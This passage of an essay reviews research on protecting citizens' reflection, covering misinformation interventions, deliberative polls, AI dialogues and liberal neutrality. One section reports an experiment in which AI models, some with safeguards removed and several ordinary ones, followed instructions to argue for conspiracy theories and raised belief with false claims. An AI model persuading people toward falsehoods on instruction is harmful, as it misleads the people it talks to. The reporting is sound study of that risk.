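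The defenders' main reply is the reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues, which used data from 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discernment without adding suspicion. Van der Linden is a co-author, so an independent check would be useful, but that is not a reason to dismiss so much data. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of headlines. Players will look discerning if the false headlines use the techniques the game teaches and the true ones are bland, but they will also reject true headlines that are alarming.

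In six experiments, supporters of the games also tried to improve them by adding exercises in which players judged headlines and learned whether they were right. These players became more discerning than people who played without feedback, mostly because they got better at recognising real news. The older games had given players a lot of practice at spotting tricks but very little at recognising when a headline didn't use any.

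Skills also fade. In five experiments with 11,759 participants, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of videos and written lessons could last a month, while those of games wore off sooner. People who remembered the lesson better kept more of the benefit, and a reminder helped restore it.

Lessons on manipulation often warn against emotional language, which is useful advice for judging rumours but doubtful advice for judging moral claims. A resident who truthfully describes how a bull dies will probably use emotional language, as many campaigners against slavery did. A population that learned to treat strong feeling as a sign of deceit might find some moral mistakes harder to notice.

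### Media literacy and the cost of suspicion

Media literacy training teaches people how to evaluate sources and claims. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a minimal version in 2020, using a list of tips that Facebook had shown its users, such as checking who published a story. A representative sample of Americans rated mainstream headlines as more accurate than false ones, and the tips widened that gap by 26.5 percent. Belief in both kinds fell, but belief in the false ones fell further. Several weeks later, the gap was still wider among Americans who had seen the tips. In India, the tips helped a highly educated online sample for a short time and had no effect on people in a largely rural area.

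In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and Zhang (2024) looked more closely at the loss of belief in true claims. They ran experiments on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to test fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, along with three alternatives designed to avoid that loss. Every intervention reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Hoes told the University of Zurich that in many Western democracies reliable news is "still much more common than misinformation", so added suspicion is harmful there, as it was for the residents who took the town's course.

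Some loss of trust may be acceptable if false beliefs do much more damage than missed truths, as they might when a rumour sets off a riot. The effect on trust also depends on what the lesson tells people to look for. In 2024 Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Hoes gave 3,919 Americans tips on spotting false news, tips on recognising reliable news, or both. All three versions made people better at telling true news from false. The tips on reliable news worked by making people more willing to believe true stories. The combined version worked best when three-quarters of the headlines were true, which is closer to what people usually see. Hoes (2026) has since suggested focusing on helping people find trustworthy material.

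The strongest evidence for lasting skill comes from a much longer course. Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a government agency in the Indian state of Bihar to teach schoolchildren about health misinformation over four months (*Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025). The trial covered about 13,500 students in 583 villages. Students who took the course became better at telling true from false information and were still better four months after it ended. They had also improved at judging political claims, which the course hadn't covered, and their parents had become more discerning too.

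This intervention comes close to passing the whole test, because the skill lasted and carried over to a new subject. It also worked in the kind of place where Facebook's tips had failed. But the researchers measured only judgments like whether a remedy cures a disease, which are easier than deciding what a society owes its animals.

### A weekend in Dallas

Organised deliberation deals with values and policies directly. In September 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel in Dallas for an event called America in One Room (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). The research organisation NORC recruited the voters from a nationally representative panel, and also recruited a control group of 844 who stayed at home but answered much the same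 questions.

Participants received briefings with the best arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefings for balance. From Thursday evening to Sunday, participants alternated between moderated groups of about 13 people and larger sessions where they questioned experts. Nobody had to reach agreement or vote in front of the others. At the end, each person privately rated every proposal again from 0 to 10.

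Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On 20 of them, Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer together compared with the control group. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal status fell from 79 to 40 percent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. The fact that both parties moved is some evidence that people were weighing arguments, but it doesn't show whether such events tend to favour one political direction overall.

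Deliberators who had chosen 0 or 10 at the start became more moderate on all 26 proposals. Some of that would happen anyway, since a person at the end of a scale can move only one way. But on every proposal, they moved more than people in the control group who had also started at the extremes.

Democrats' average rating of Republicans on the feeling thermometer also rose, from 19 to 33 degrees, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly moved. The partisans with the most extreme opinions generally warmed the most. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that they may have had the least serious contact with the other side beforehand. The conversation seems to matter, because in earlier events of this kind, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

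Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed up with both groups. By July 2020, ten months after the event, most of the changes in opinion had faded. Participants' average score on immigration, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), had fallen from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then risen back to 4.01. When participants were compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear. The warmer feelings had largely faded too.

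This needn't count against the event, since the test is whether people keep a skill, not an opinion. Some changes in behaviour did last. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own political opinions were worth hearing. Right after the weekend, they were no better than before at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress, but ten months later they had improved. They must have learned this on their own, which suggests the weekend had made them more attentive.

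The most striking difference a year later was in voting intention, and it is harder to interpret. Among the participants, 59.5 percent intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump. In the control group the figures were 44.6 and 40.8 percent, much closer to the actual result. The researchers attribute the difference to a "civic awakening" and estimate how much of it came through four channels: changes of opinion over the weekend, attention to the campaign, confidence in one's own views, and political knowledge. Together, the four estimates account for only about 2 points of the 15-point gap in support for Biden. The groups also differed at the start. The control group was about a third of a point more conservative on the policy scale, and its share of members with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher. The researchers adjusted for differences like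 these, but people who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing politics may differ in ways that surveys don't record.

America in One Room therefore gives good evidence that ordinary partisans can reconsider their views, and some evidence that taking part makes them more engaged citizens. We can't tell from it whether they became better at judging arguments they hadn't heard before. Researchers could find out by asking both groups, a year later, to judge good and bad arguments on each side of an unfamiliar issue.

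### Warmer feelings and democratic rules

Making people like each other more might help them reflect, if hostility stops them from listening. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 short treatments, designed by academics and campaigners, in one experiment with 32,059 Americans. The treatments included a quiz that Democrats and Republicans took together, a meditation on friendship and a video of opponents getting along. Many of them reduced dislike of the other party, and the most effective ones introduced people to likeable individuals who disagreed with them. The sociologist Robb Willer, who helped lead the project, discussed evidence that the effects lasted in an interview, *How to reduce partisan animosity* (Grossmann, 2023).

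Fewer treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring a court's ruling to help one's own party. Voelkel and colleagues found that the most effective of these either corrected people's false beliefs about what their opponents thought or warned of what happens when a democracy collapses. So reducing people's dislike of their opponents did not reliably make them more willing to follow democratic rules. A resident of the bullring town could become fond of her neighbour the breeder and still want the mayor to close the ring without a vote.

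A correction can remove an obstacle to reflection if it shows someone that her opponents are less malicious than she thought. But she has learned only one fact about that group, and she may later be just as wrong about another.

### Can a chatbot argue people out of a conspiracy theory?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the idea that people keep believing conspiracy theories because nobody has answered their particular reasons. Participants each described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell somewhat. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2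 percent of the AI's claims as true and none as false.

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published data contained stray rows from a coding error and that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. These errors don't seem to have produced the effect. In September 2026, Costello and his co-authors released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, in which the reduction is still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

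Later experiments help explain why the method works. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the dialogue in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Belief fell further when the AI relied on factual argument, but there was no similar link with storytelling or efforts to build rapport. An experiment with nearly 1,000 people, described in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method worked just as well when people thought they were talking to a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the result to antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are among the oldest. By comparison, Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* that other approaches have achieved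 modest reductions.

These results suggest that many believers can still respond to evidence, but they don't show that the dialogue makes anyone a better judge of the next theory. Costello, Rabb and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). They recruited people who suspected a plot behind the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. Within days of each event, a conversation with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat on another subject, and it also worked better than a sheet listing the known facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so in that experiment the AI relied more on urging caution and asking people what evidence would change their minds.

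The researchers then followed up after new events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman hiding on his property. Among people who had talked to the AI about the first attempt, the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden were about half those of others. The Kirk follow-up was less encouraging. A month after their conversations, participants were no less likely than others to see a conspiracy behind a mass shooting at a Michigan church, although they scored about 3 points lower on a general measure of conspiracy belief.

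Even the better result shows only that people became less suspicious. Some conspiracies are real, such as the Watergate burglary, and someone who has learned to doubt every conspiracy claim would miss them. A test of skill would mix real conspiracies with imaginary ones and measure whether people got better at telling them apart.

The most important follow-up tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told an AI to argue either for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. In another experiment, the ordinary version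 of GPT-4o had nearly the same effects. In both experiments, people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more cooperative than people who heard the case against it did.

Participants couldn't check factual claims while chatting, so false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. If the dialogues had improved people's judgment, the false claims should have been less persuasive. The original method therefore helped people largely because the machine made true claims and whoever instructed it was honest.

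There were some signs of a truth advantage. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, 16 percent of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. When the researchers revealed the deception and corrected the false claims straight afterwards, belief fell below its starting level. People were also much more willing to post publicly against a theory after hearing the case against it than to post in its favour after hearing the case for it, perhaps because they are more careful when their reputation is at stake.

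When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief it caused when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which it ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining effect shows the limits of checking facts one by one, because an AI can mislead people by choosing which true facts to present. Among four newer models the researchers tried, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to promote the theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points, so companies can evidently build models that resist this use.

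### Machines that write a group's common ground

AI can also assist a discussion without arguing for any side. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that one language model then drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how far each participant would endorse them. The members rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner, and the system revises it.

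In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements gave minorities weight in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave them somewhat more.

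Less division is a change in opinion, though, and nobody tested whether the members could handle the next disagreement better without the machine. Writing a criticism of a statement is good practice in reasoning, but the system takes over finding words an opponent could accept, which may be the skill people most need to exercise. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants never deal with each other directly, so they would lack the personal contact that Fishkin and colleagues think made the partisans in Dallas warm to each other.

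Critics also question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that a system designed to produce agreement may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas didn't think people should steer their discussions towards consensus. Everyone in the bullring town might sign a statement saying only that tradition and animal welfare both matter, without understanding any better why they disagree.

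It is unclear how many people would use such a system. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, although they hadn't seen what the AI could produce. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies a more basic limit, which is that each participant still has to read, think and write, even if a machine can combine thousands of opinions in moments.

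### The interventions compared

Researchers measured different things in each case, so the sizes of the effects can't rank these methods. A fairer comparison would give people from every trial the same unfamiliar claims and arguments six months later, with equal numbers of good and bad ones on each side. Until someone does that, the evidence looks like this:

| Intervention | Skill gained | Belief or attitude shifted | Duration | Side effects and risks |
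|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | None; people use the skills they have | About 10% less intention to share false headlines | A day in the Twitter trial | People may learn to ignore them |
| Warning labels | None | 28% less belief in labelled false headlines | Depends on labels staying in place | Unlabelled falsehoods can look truer |
| Inoculation games and videos | Recognising techniques; gains in discernment disputed for games | Less belief in false headlines | Up to a month for videos, less for games | Less belief in true headlines in some studies |
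| Short media literacy tips | Modest gain in discernment | Less belief in false headlines | Several weeks in the United States | Less belief in true headlines |
| Four-month school course in Bihar | Better discernment, including on a new subject | More reliance on science | At least four months | Takes far more time |
| America in One Room | More knowledge and attention; judgment of new arguments untested | Parties closer on 20 of 26 divisive proposals | Opinions mostly faded within ten months; engagement lasted | Unexplained difference in voting |
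| Treatments for partisan dislike | Not tested | Warmer feelings towards opponents | Some lasting effects | Support for undemocratic practices often unchanged |
| AI dialogues about conspiracies | Mixed evidence from new events | About 20% less belief | At least two months | The same method can spread false beliefs |
| AI-written group statements | Not tested | Groups less divided | Unknown | People may lose practice in finding common ground |

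## Can the protection be defined without favouring some values?

Suppose the bullring town's council pays for a school course in judging claims and invites residents to a weekend of discussion like the one in Dallas. The resident who loves the bullring is suspicious. Her attachment to it comes from her grandfather and from thirty summers in the same two seats, and she doubts that this will count for much at an event where everyone has to give reasons. If people who reflect more tend to turn against bullfighting, a council that promotes reflection is helping her opponents, even if it takes no position on the issue.

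She could mean that the council's reasons favour the other side, or that the results do. Political philosophers have long argued about which of these a fair government should avoid.

### Aims and effects

A rule has *neutrality of aim* if its justification doesn't rest on a contested view of the good life. It has *neutrality of effect* if it leaves every set of values about equally easy to hold and pass on. A ban on drumming near a hospital at night is neutral in aim, because believers and atheists both want patients to sleep, but it isn't neutral in effect if one congregation in the town worships with drums at midnight.

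In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz took neutrality to mean helping or hindering the parties equally. He doubted that governments could fully achieve this and thought they shouldn't try, since they have good reason to support valuable ways of life. Will Kymlicka replied in 1989 that liberals such as Rawls had never wanted equal results. Where people are free to speak, join groups and leave them, ways of life that few find worthwhile will lose members. Liberals accept that, but they object when a government justifies its policies by ranking some ways of life above others. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls abandoned neutrality of effect as impracticable, because a society's basic institutions are bound to influence which beliefs last and win followers.

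Protecting reflection has unequal effects. Parents whose religion requires them to avoid outside opinions will find it harder to keep their children in the faith in a town with a free press than in one with a censor. But censorship also has unequal effects, and so does every way of ordering a news feed. Even MacAskill's societal primary goods do more for people who want abundance than for people who value poverty as a discipline. Since no arrangement is neutral in effect, the resident can't fairly demand one that is. She can still ask how heavy the burden is and whether the council could have made it lighter.

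### The swap test

Neutrality of aim is hard to check, because people can give high-minded reasons for partisan rules. One practical test is to swap the values in a case, keep everything else the same, and see whether the rule's verdict changes.

One possible rule is that whoever ranks the town's news must not secretly bury one side of a public dispute. The company broke this rule by promoting footage of wounded bulls and burying posts by people who love bullfighting. After the swap, the company promotes footage of graceful matadors and buries posts by vets. It still breaks the rule, so the rule passes. Ammann's objection to the cult that made Elsa love jazz also passes, because it would apply equally to a cult that made her love opera.

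Now suppose the school tells its teachers to make pupils question inherited customs. A boy who calls bullfighting a fine tradition has to defend his view for ten minutes, while a girl who calls it barbaric wins praise for thinking independently. For the swap, imagine that the town gave up bullfighting a century ago and the boy wants to bring it back. The inherited custom is now to leave bulls alone, so the girl should have to defend her view. If the teacher still questions only the boy, the real policy is to question support for bullfighting. The school could fix this by asking every pupil to give reasons and answer the best objection.

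Anyone who uses the test has to swap the values and keep the conduct the same. If the ring's opponents forged photographs and its supporters didn't, then in the swapped case the supporters must be the ones who forged them, and the opponents must not have. Otherwise any rule against lying would fail the test whenever one side lied more.

The test also misses some burdens. Suppose the council requires speakers at its meetings to submit written evidence a week in advance. The rule is the same for everybody and gives the same verdict after any swap. But the vets have studies to submit, while the breeders learned by working with animals and have never written down much of what they know. Someone who cares about fairness to the breeders has to look at the rule's effects as well.

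### Must everyone who believes something answer to reasons?

An even-handed rule still needs a justification. The resident may ask why she should accept rules that give such importance to reasons. The most ambitious answer comes from Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism.

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce compared ways of settling an opinion. A person can cling to what she already thinks, or a state can impose one doctrine and punish dissent. Peirce thought neither would work for long, because people keep meeting others who think differently and start to wonder whether their own opinions are accidents of birth. He argued that the only lasting way to settle doubt is to use a method that lets something outside our opinions correct them.

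Cheryl Misak, in *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000), and Robert Talisse, in *Democracy and Moral Conflict* (2009), turned this into an argument about politics. When the resident believes that bullfighting is acceptable, she takes it to be true. She couldn't sensibly say, "Bullfighting is acceptable, but all the reasons show that it isn't." So she is committed to the claim that her belief stands up to reasons and evidence. To find out whether it does, she must be able to hear objections, including those from people whose experience is unlike hers. That requires free speech, reliable news, decent schools and safety for dissenters. Her opponent needs the same things, because he also takes his belief to be true.

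If this argument works, the council can justify its policy by appealing to what both camps already do as believers. The argument also applies to people who expect to win every vote and so have no interest in protecting minorities. Talisse thinks it is more neutral than Dewey's view, which requires citizens to accept democracy as a whole way of life that many of them could reasonably reject.

Misak and Talisse can reply that even people who rely on authority, who look like an exception, trust it for reasons, and that those reasons could fail. A woman who believes that animals exist for human use because her church teaches it might trust the church because of its leaders' wisdom or her experience of prayer. Reasons for trusting a church have failed before. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that a document supposedly giving the pope authority over the western Roman Empire was a forgery,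 and Catholic scholars eventually accepted this. Relying on an authority is often a sensible response to evidence, and nearly everyone does it with doctors.

A harder case is a man who says that God spoke to him and that no argument could ever count against it. The Peircean can reply that a conviction isn't really a belief if no evidence or argument could bear on it, but this comes close to settling the dispute by definition. The man can agree to call his conviction faith and go on living and voting by it.

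Tradition raises another problem, because much of it consists of habits and attachments. A boy who goes to bullfights with his grandfather may never form an opinion about whether they are acceptable. But once somebody proposes a ban, people who want to keep bullfighting have to claim that it is worth keeping, and that claim can be right or wrong.

A larger problem is that someone can answer to reasons without welcoming every argument. A believer can accept that her faith should survive honest scrutiny and still expect some arguments to mislead her. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, an AI's false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones, so it would have been reasonable to refuse to chat with it. A parent who keeps her children away from clever atheists may be reasoning the same way. She needs some way to discover that she has shut out the wrong people, but a few trusted elders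 could read the hostile books on everyone's behalf. Similarly, a ruler could listen to dissidents in private and forbid them to speak to anyone else. The Peircean argument gives every believer a reason to keep inquiry alive somewhere, but it doesn't show that everybody must be free to join in, or that inquiry matters more to a mother than her children's salvation.

Critics also charge that the project brings in a contested ideal, the examined life that Socrates thought was the only one worth living. The charge is fair if the council wants people to examine their lives, but weaker if it only keeps the means of doing so available, as a public library offers books without making anyone read. This reply works well for adults but less well for children, who can't choose whether to use an ability until somebody has helped them develop it through practice.

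### The Amish and the reading books

American courts have faced this problem in two well-known cases about schooling. *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerns three fathers from Amish communities, which live by farming and keep apart from the modern world. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but the fathers withdrew theirs at 14 and 15, after the eighth grade, because they believed high school would endanger the whole family's salvation. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them five dollars each.

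The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. The law applied to everyone, but Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a rule "neutral on its face" can still be unfair in its application. In his view, this law would force the Amish either to join the wider society or to move somewhere more tolerant. The state argued that citizens need schooling to take part in democracy, and that children who later left the community would be unprepared for life outside it. Burger answered that one or two more years of school would add little, that the state had no specific evidence about people who left, and that the Amish had supported themselves and obeyed the law for over two centuries.

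Part of Burger's reasoning fails the swap test. He wrote that the Constitution's religion clauses would not have protected the Amish if they had rejected modern values on philosophical grounds, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond. Two families could therefore take their children out of school at the same age to do the same farm work, and only the religious family would win. This difference in treatment is not neutral, even if a defender can explain it by pointing out that the Constitution singles out religion and that Burger had to apply it.

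Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's but barely considered what the children wanted. He wrote that a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with Amish tradition to do so.

The second case began in Tennessee in 1983, when Vicki Frost found a story about telepathy in her daughter's school reader. According to the 1987 ruling in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (Justia), she spent more than 200 hours reviewing the series and listed seventeen kinds of material that offended her Christian beliefs, including evolution, magic and pacifism. At first the school let objectors' children use older books. The school board then ended this arrangement, schools suspended several children who refused to read the new series, and seven families sued.

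The schools taught "critical reading", in which pupils evaluate what they read and compare the ideas in it. The parents agreed that their children needed this skill, but Frost testified that she did not want them to make critical judgments where the Bible provides the answer. The council in the bullring town would face the same conflict.

The appeals court ruled for the school board. It held that reading about an idea differs from having to affirm it, and that no pupil had been made to profess or deny any belief. It also distinguished civil tolerance from religious tolerance. Schools could teach pupils to "live and let live", but could not require them to agree that all religions are equally good roads to God. This reasoning passes the swap test, because an atheist's child in a district with pious textbooks would also have to read them but could not be made to pray.

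Frost had a point about repetition, which the distinction leaves out. She could accept an occasional reference to pacifism or to rebellion against parents, but objected to meeting such themes over and over. Eight years of stories can change a child who never has to affirm anything, much as a stream of genuine footage changed the bullring town. Parents could at least inspect the textbooks, though it took 200 hours. A more balanced series probably wouldn't have satisfied Frost, because she thought some themes were unacceptable however the books presented them. Her side's expert wanted more about Christianity and Judaism, and the court noted that followers of smaller religions might then have felt slighted.

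The law has since become more favourable to parents like Frost. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that a Maryland school district had to let objecting parents withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters while their lawsuit continued.

The political theorist William Galston would give families like these considerable freedom. In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), he argued that liberalism exists mainly to let different ways of life flourish side by side, a task he traced to Europe's struggles over religious difference after the Reformation. He thought a state that promotes self-direction through reason takes sides against citizens who live by faith or custom, and that people have a right to live unexamined lives as well as examined ones. He thought the state may insist on the abilities people need to take part in society,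 but shouldn't encourage children to be sceptical about their parents' way of life.

Gutmann puts deliberative citizenship first. In *Civic Education and Social Diversity*, also from 1995, she argued that the skills children need as citizens are mostly the same ones they need to think about how to live. A pupil who learns to ask "How do you know?" about the bombing of Hiroshima can ask it again at the family dinner table. A school can avoid aiming at religious doubt, but it can't teach these skills in a way that limits their use to politics.

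Gutmann seems right about the skills, and Galston about the effects. They also disagree less than they seem to, because Galston wants everyone to be really free to leave their community. He says this requires knowing that alternatives exist, being able to assess them, not having been brainwashed, and being able to manage in another way of life. These conditions cover a large part of the capacity for reflection. Rawls asked for less when he suggested that schools should at least teach children their civic rights, so that they know abandoning their religion is not a crime. An Amish child may learn that by the eighth grade and still be unable to imagine leaving.

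The remaining question is how much practice a child needs, and studies of people who left could help answer it. It also matters whether a gentler method would work. If the older books in Hawkins County taught pupils to compare ideas just as well as the new ones did, the board burdened the families without adding any protection for their children's reflection.

### Does deliberation pull people in one direction?

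The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner similarly suspected that organised discussion was "a power grab by the articulate class", meaning people who are good at deliberating and expect it to produce the policies they want. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) quote this charge in *Is Deliberation Neutral?* and try to test it. They reasoned that if deliberation has a hidden bias, it should show up across many events on unrelated subjects.

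The researchers used deliberative polls, like the one Fishkin's team held in Dallas, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. They collected 65 statements on which participants' opinions had changed significantly. Coders who didn't know the purpose of the study rated how far each statement expressed liberal, cosmopolitan, egalitarian or collectivist values, and how far it favoured sustainability. The researchers then checked whether support tended to rise for statements that scored high on a value, counting a rise from 36 to 51 percent, for example, as +15.

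| Value in the statement | Correlation with the change in support |
|---|---|
| Liberal, as opposed to conservative | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitan, as opposed to nationalist | 0.21 |
| Egalitarian, as opposed to hierarchical | 0.17 |
| Collectivist, as opposed to individualist | 0.11 |
| Favouring sustainability | −0.13 |

Participants moved somewhat towards cosmopolitan views, but neither left nor right overall. The correlation of 0.21 means that cosmopolitanism accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in how support changed. The egalitarian result is weaker and could easily be due to chance. Gastil and colleagues also count the collectivist result as marginally significant, with a 9 percent probability of arising by chance, but for 65 statements a correlation of 0.11 has a probability of about 19 percent. They had no data on statements where opinion did not change, so the true lean could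 be smaller or larger. They present the study mainly as a demonstration of the method.

The clearest shifts came on 25 statements of fact, such as the claim that free trade creates jobs. Among these, the correlation was 0.43 with cosmopolitan values and 0.53 with collectivist values. Participants may have learned things that happen to support a cosmopolitan outlook, in which case the shift is what deliberation is meant to produce. Or the briefing papers may have been slanted towards that outlook. The correlations fit both explanations, so choosing between them would require checking the briefings against the evidence.

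Two other studies bear on Posner's suspicion. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue in 21 deliberative polls, and found that groups did not routinely shift towards the opinions of socially advantaged members. If anything, they moved slightly away from them. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that a group's opinion tended to shift in the direction its members' statements supported. This link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but no stronger for new arguments than for familiar ones. The effect of justification suggests that participants were responding to reasons, although people can also justify false claims well, and articulate people are probably best at it. In Dallas, both parties moved away from policies they had favoured, which is also hard to reconcile with a plot by one side.

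The resident should find this mostly reassuring. A small pull towards cosmopolitan views might matter to her if the ring's supporters defend it as part of the nation's heritage. But the polls give her no reason to expect that people who deliberate will always disagree with her.

### Do people who reflect lose their religion?

Religious parents have a more specific worry, that a school course might weaken their children's faith. In 2012 the psychologists Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported in *Science* that getting people to think analytically lowered their belief in God. In one experiment, 26 people looked at pictures of Rodin's statue *The Thinker*, and 31 looked at an ancient statue of a discus thrower. The first group then rated their belief in God at 41 out of 100 on average, and the second at 62. If looking at a few pictures could lower belief this much, a four-month course might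 turn many students away from religion.

Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated the experiment with more than 900 people, using the same pictures and instructions, and found little or no effect. At a Lutheran university, people who saw *The Thinker* reported stronger belief. Other research suggested that looking at the statue doesn't make people think more analytically. Sanchez and colleagues note that the wider set of experiments has produced mixed results, with some studies finding an effect.

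Evidence still supports a weaker claim, that people who do well on tests of analytical thinking are somewhat less likely to believe in God. *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers* found only two notable exceptions to this pattern in 35 studies with over 15,000 participants. Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, tested 7,771 university students with three puzzles like the one about the bat and ball. The correlation was −0.13, so puzzle scores accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in belief. Each extra correct answer was associated with a belief rating about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. Whether students did the puzzles just before or just after the question about God made no detectable difference.

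The correlation doesn't show that reflection weakens faith. Students with religious upbringings might have had less practice with such puzzles, or people who already doubt may be drawn to analytical subjects. The pattern also varies by country. An earlier study of 13 countries found that in Britain more reflective people were slightly more religious. If reflection does reduce belief, a school course is likely to have only a small effect, because the correlation itself is small. Trick questions also test a narrow skill. A nun who spends years examining her conscience is reflecting on her values, but a puzzle about a bat and ball wouldn't detect that.

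### When a fair rule punishes one side more

The same question is more heated for rules against misinformation, because platforms that enforce them suspend more conservatives than liberals. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users who posted about the American election in October 2020, half using a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

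A difference in what people posted could explain that without political discrimination. Before the election, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The result held whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news. A platform that suspended people for sharing such links, regardless of their politics, would therefore have suspended more of Trump's supporters.

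Reason, a libertarian magazine, anticipated the obvious reply that people disagree about what counts as misinformation. Using balanced panels of raters partly addresses this, and X (formerly Twitter) applies a similar idea to individual posts through its Community Notes programme. Any participating user can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other users vote on whether the note is helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other support it.

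In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied 218,382 notes proposed from January 2023 to June 2024. About 60 percent were on posts by Republicans. Proposing a note is easy, but most don't pass the vote. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and 13 passed. Overall, 10.4 percent of notes on Republicans' posts passed, compared with 6.8 percent of those on Democrats' posts. As a result, 70 percent of the 19,569 successful notes were on Republicans' posts. In a sample of 474,394 posts, Republicans didn't post more than Democrats.

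Renault and colleagues conclude that biased raters can't explain the gap. If too many Democrats were writing notes, they argue, requiring agreement across camps should have narrowed the gap, but it widened. The two camps could still apply different standards, though. A note on a Democrat's post needs votes from people who lean Democratic. If those people were more reluctant than Republicans to approve notes against their own side, Republicans would get more notes even if both sides posted equally misleading material. Agreement between camps is therefore good evidence that a particular note is fair, but weaker evidence that both camps apply the same standard.

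Counting sanctions can't settle such questions, as an example from the bullring town shows. Each side posts a thousand photographs, and moderators remove 80 percent of the forgeries and, by mistake, 1 percent of the genuine photographs.

| | Ring's supporters | Ring's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Forged photographs | 10 | 40 |
| Forgeries removed | 8 | 32 |
| Genuine photographs removed by mistake | 10 | 10 |
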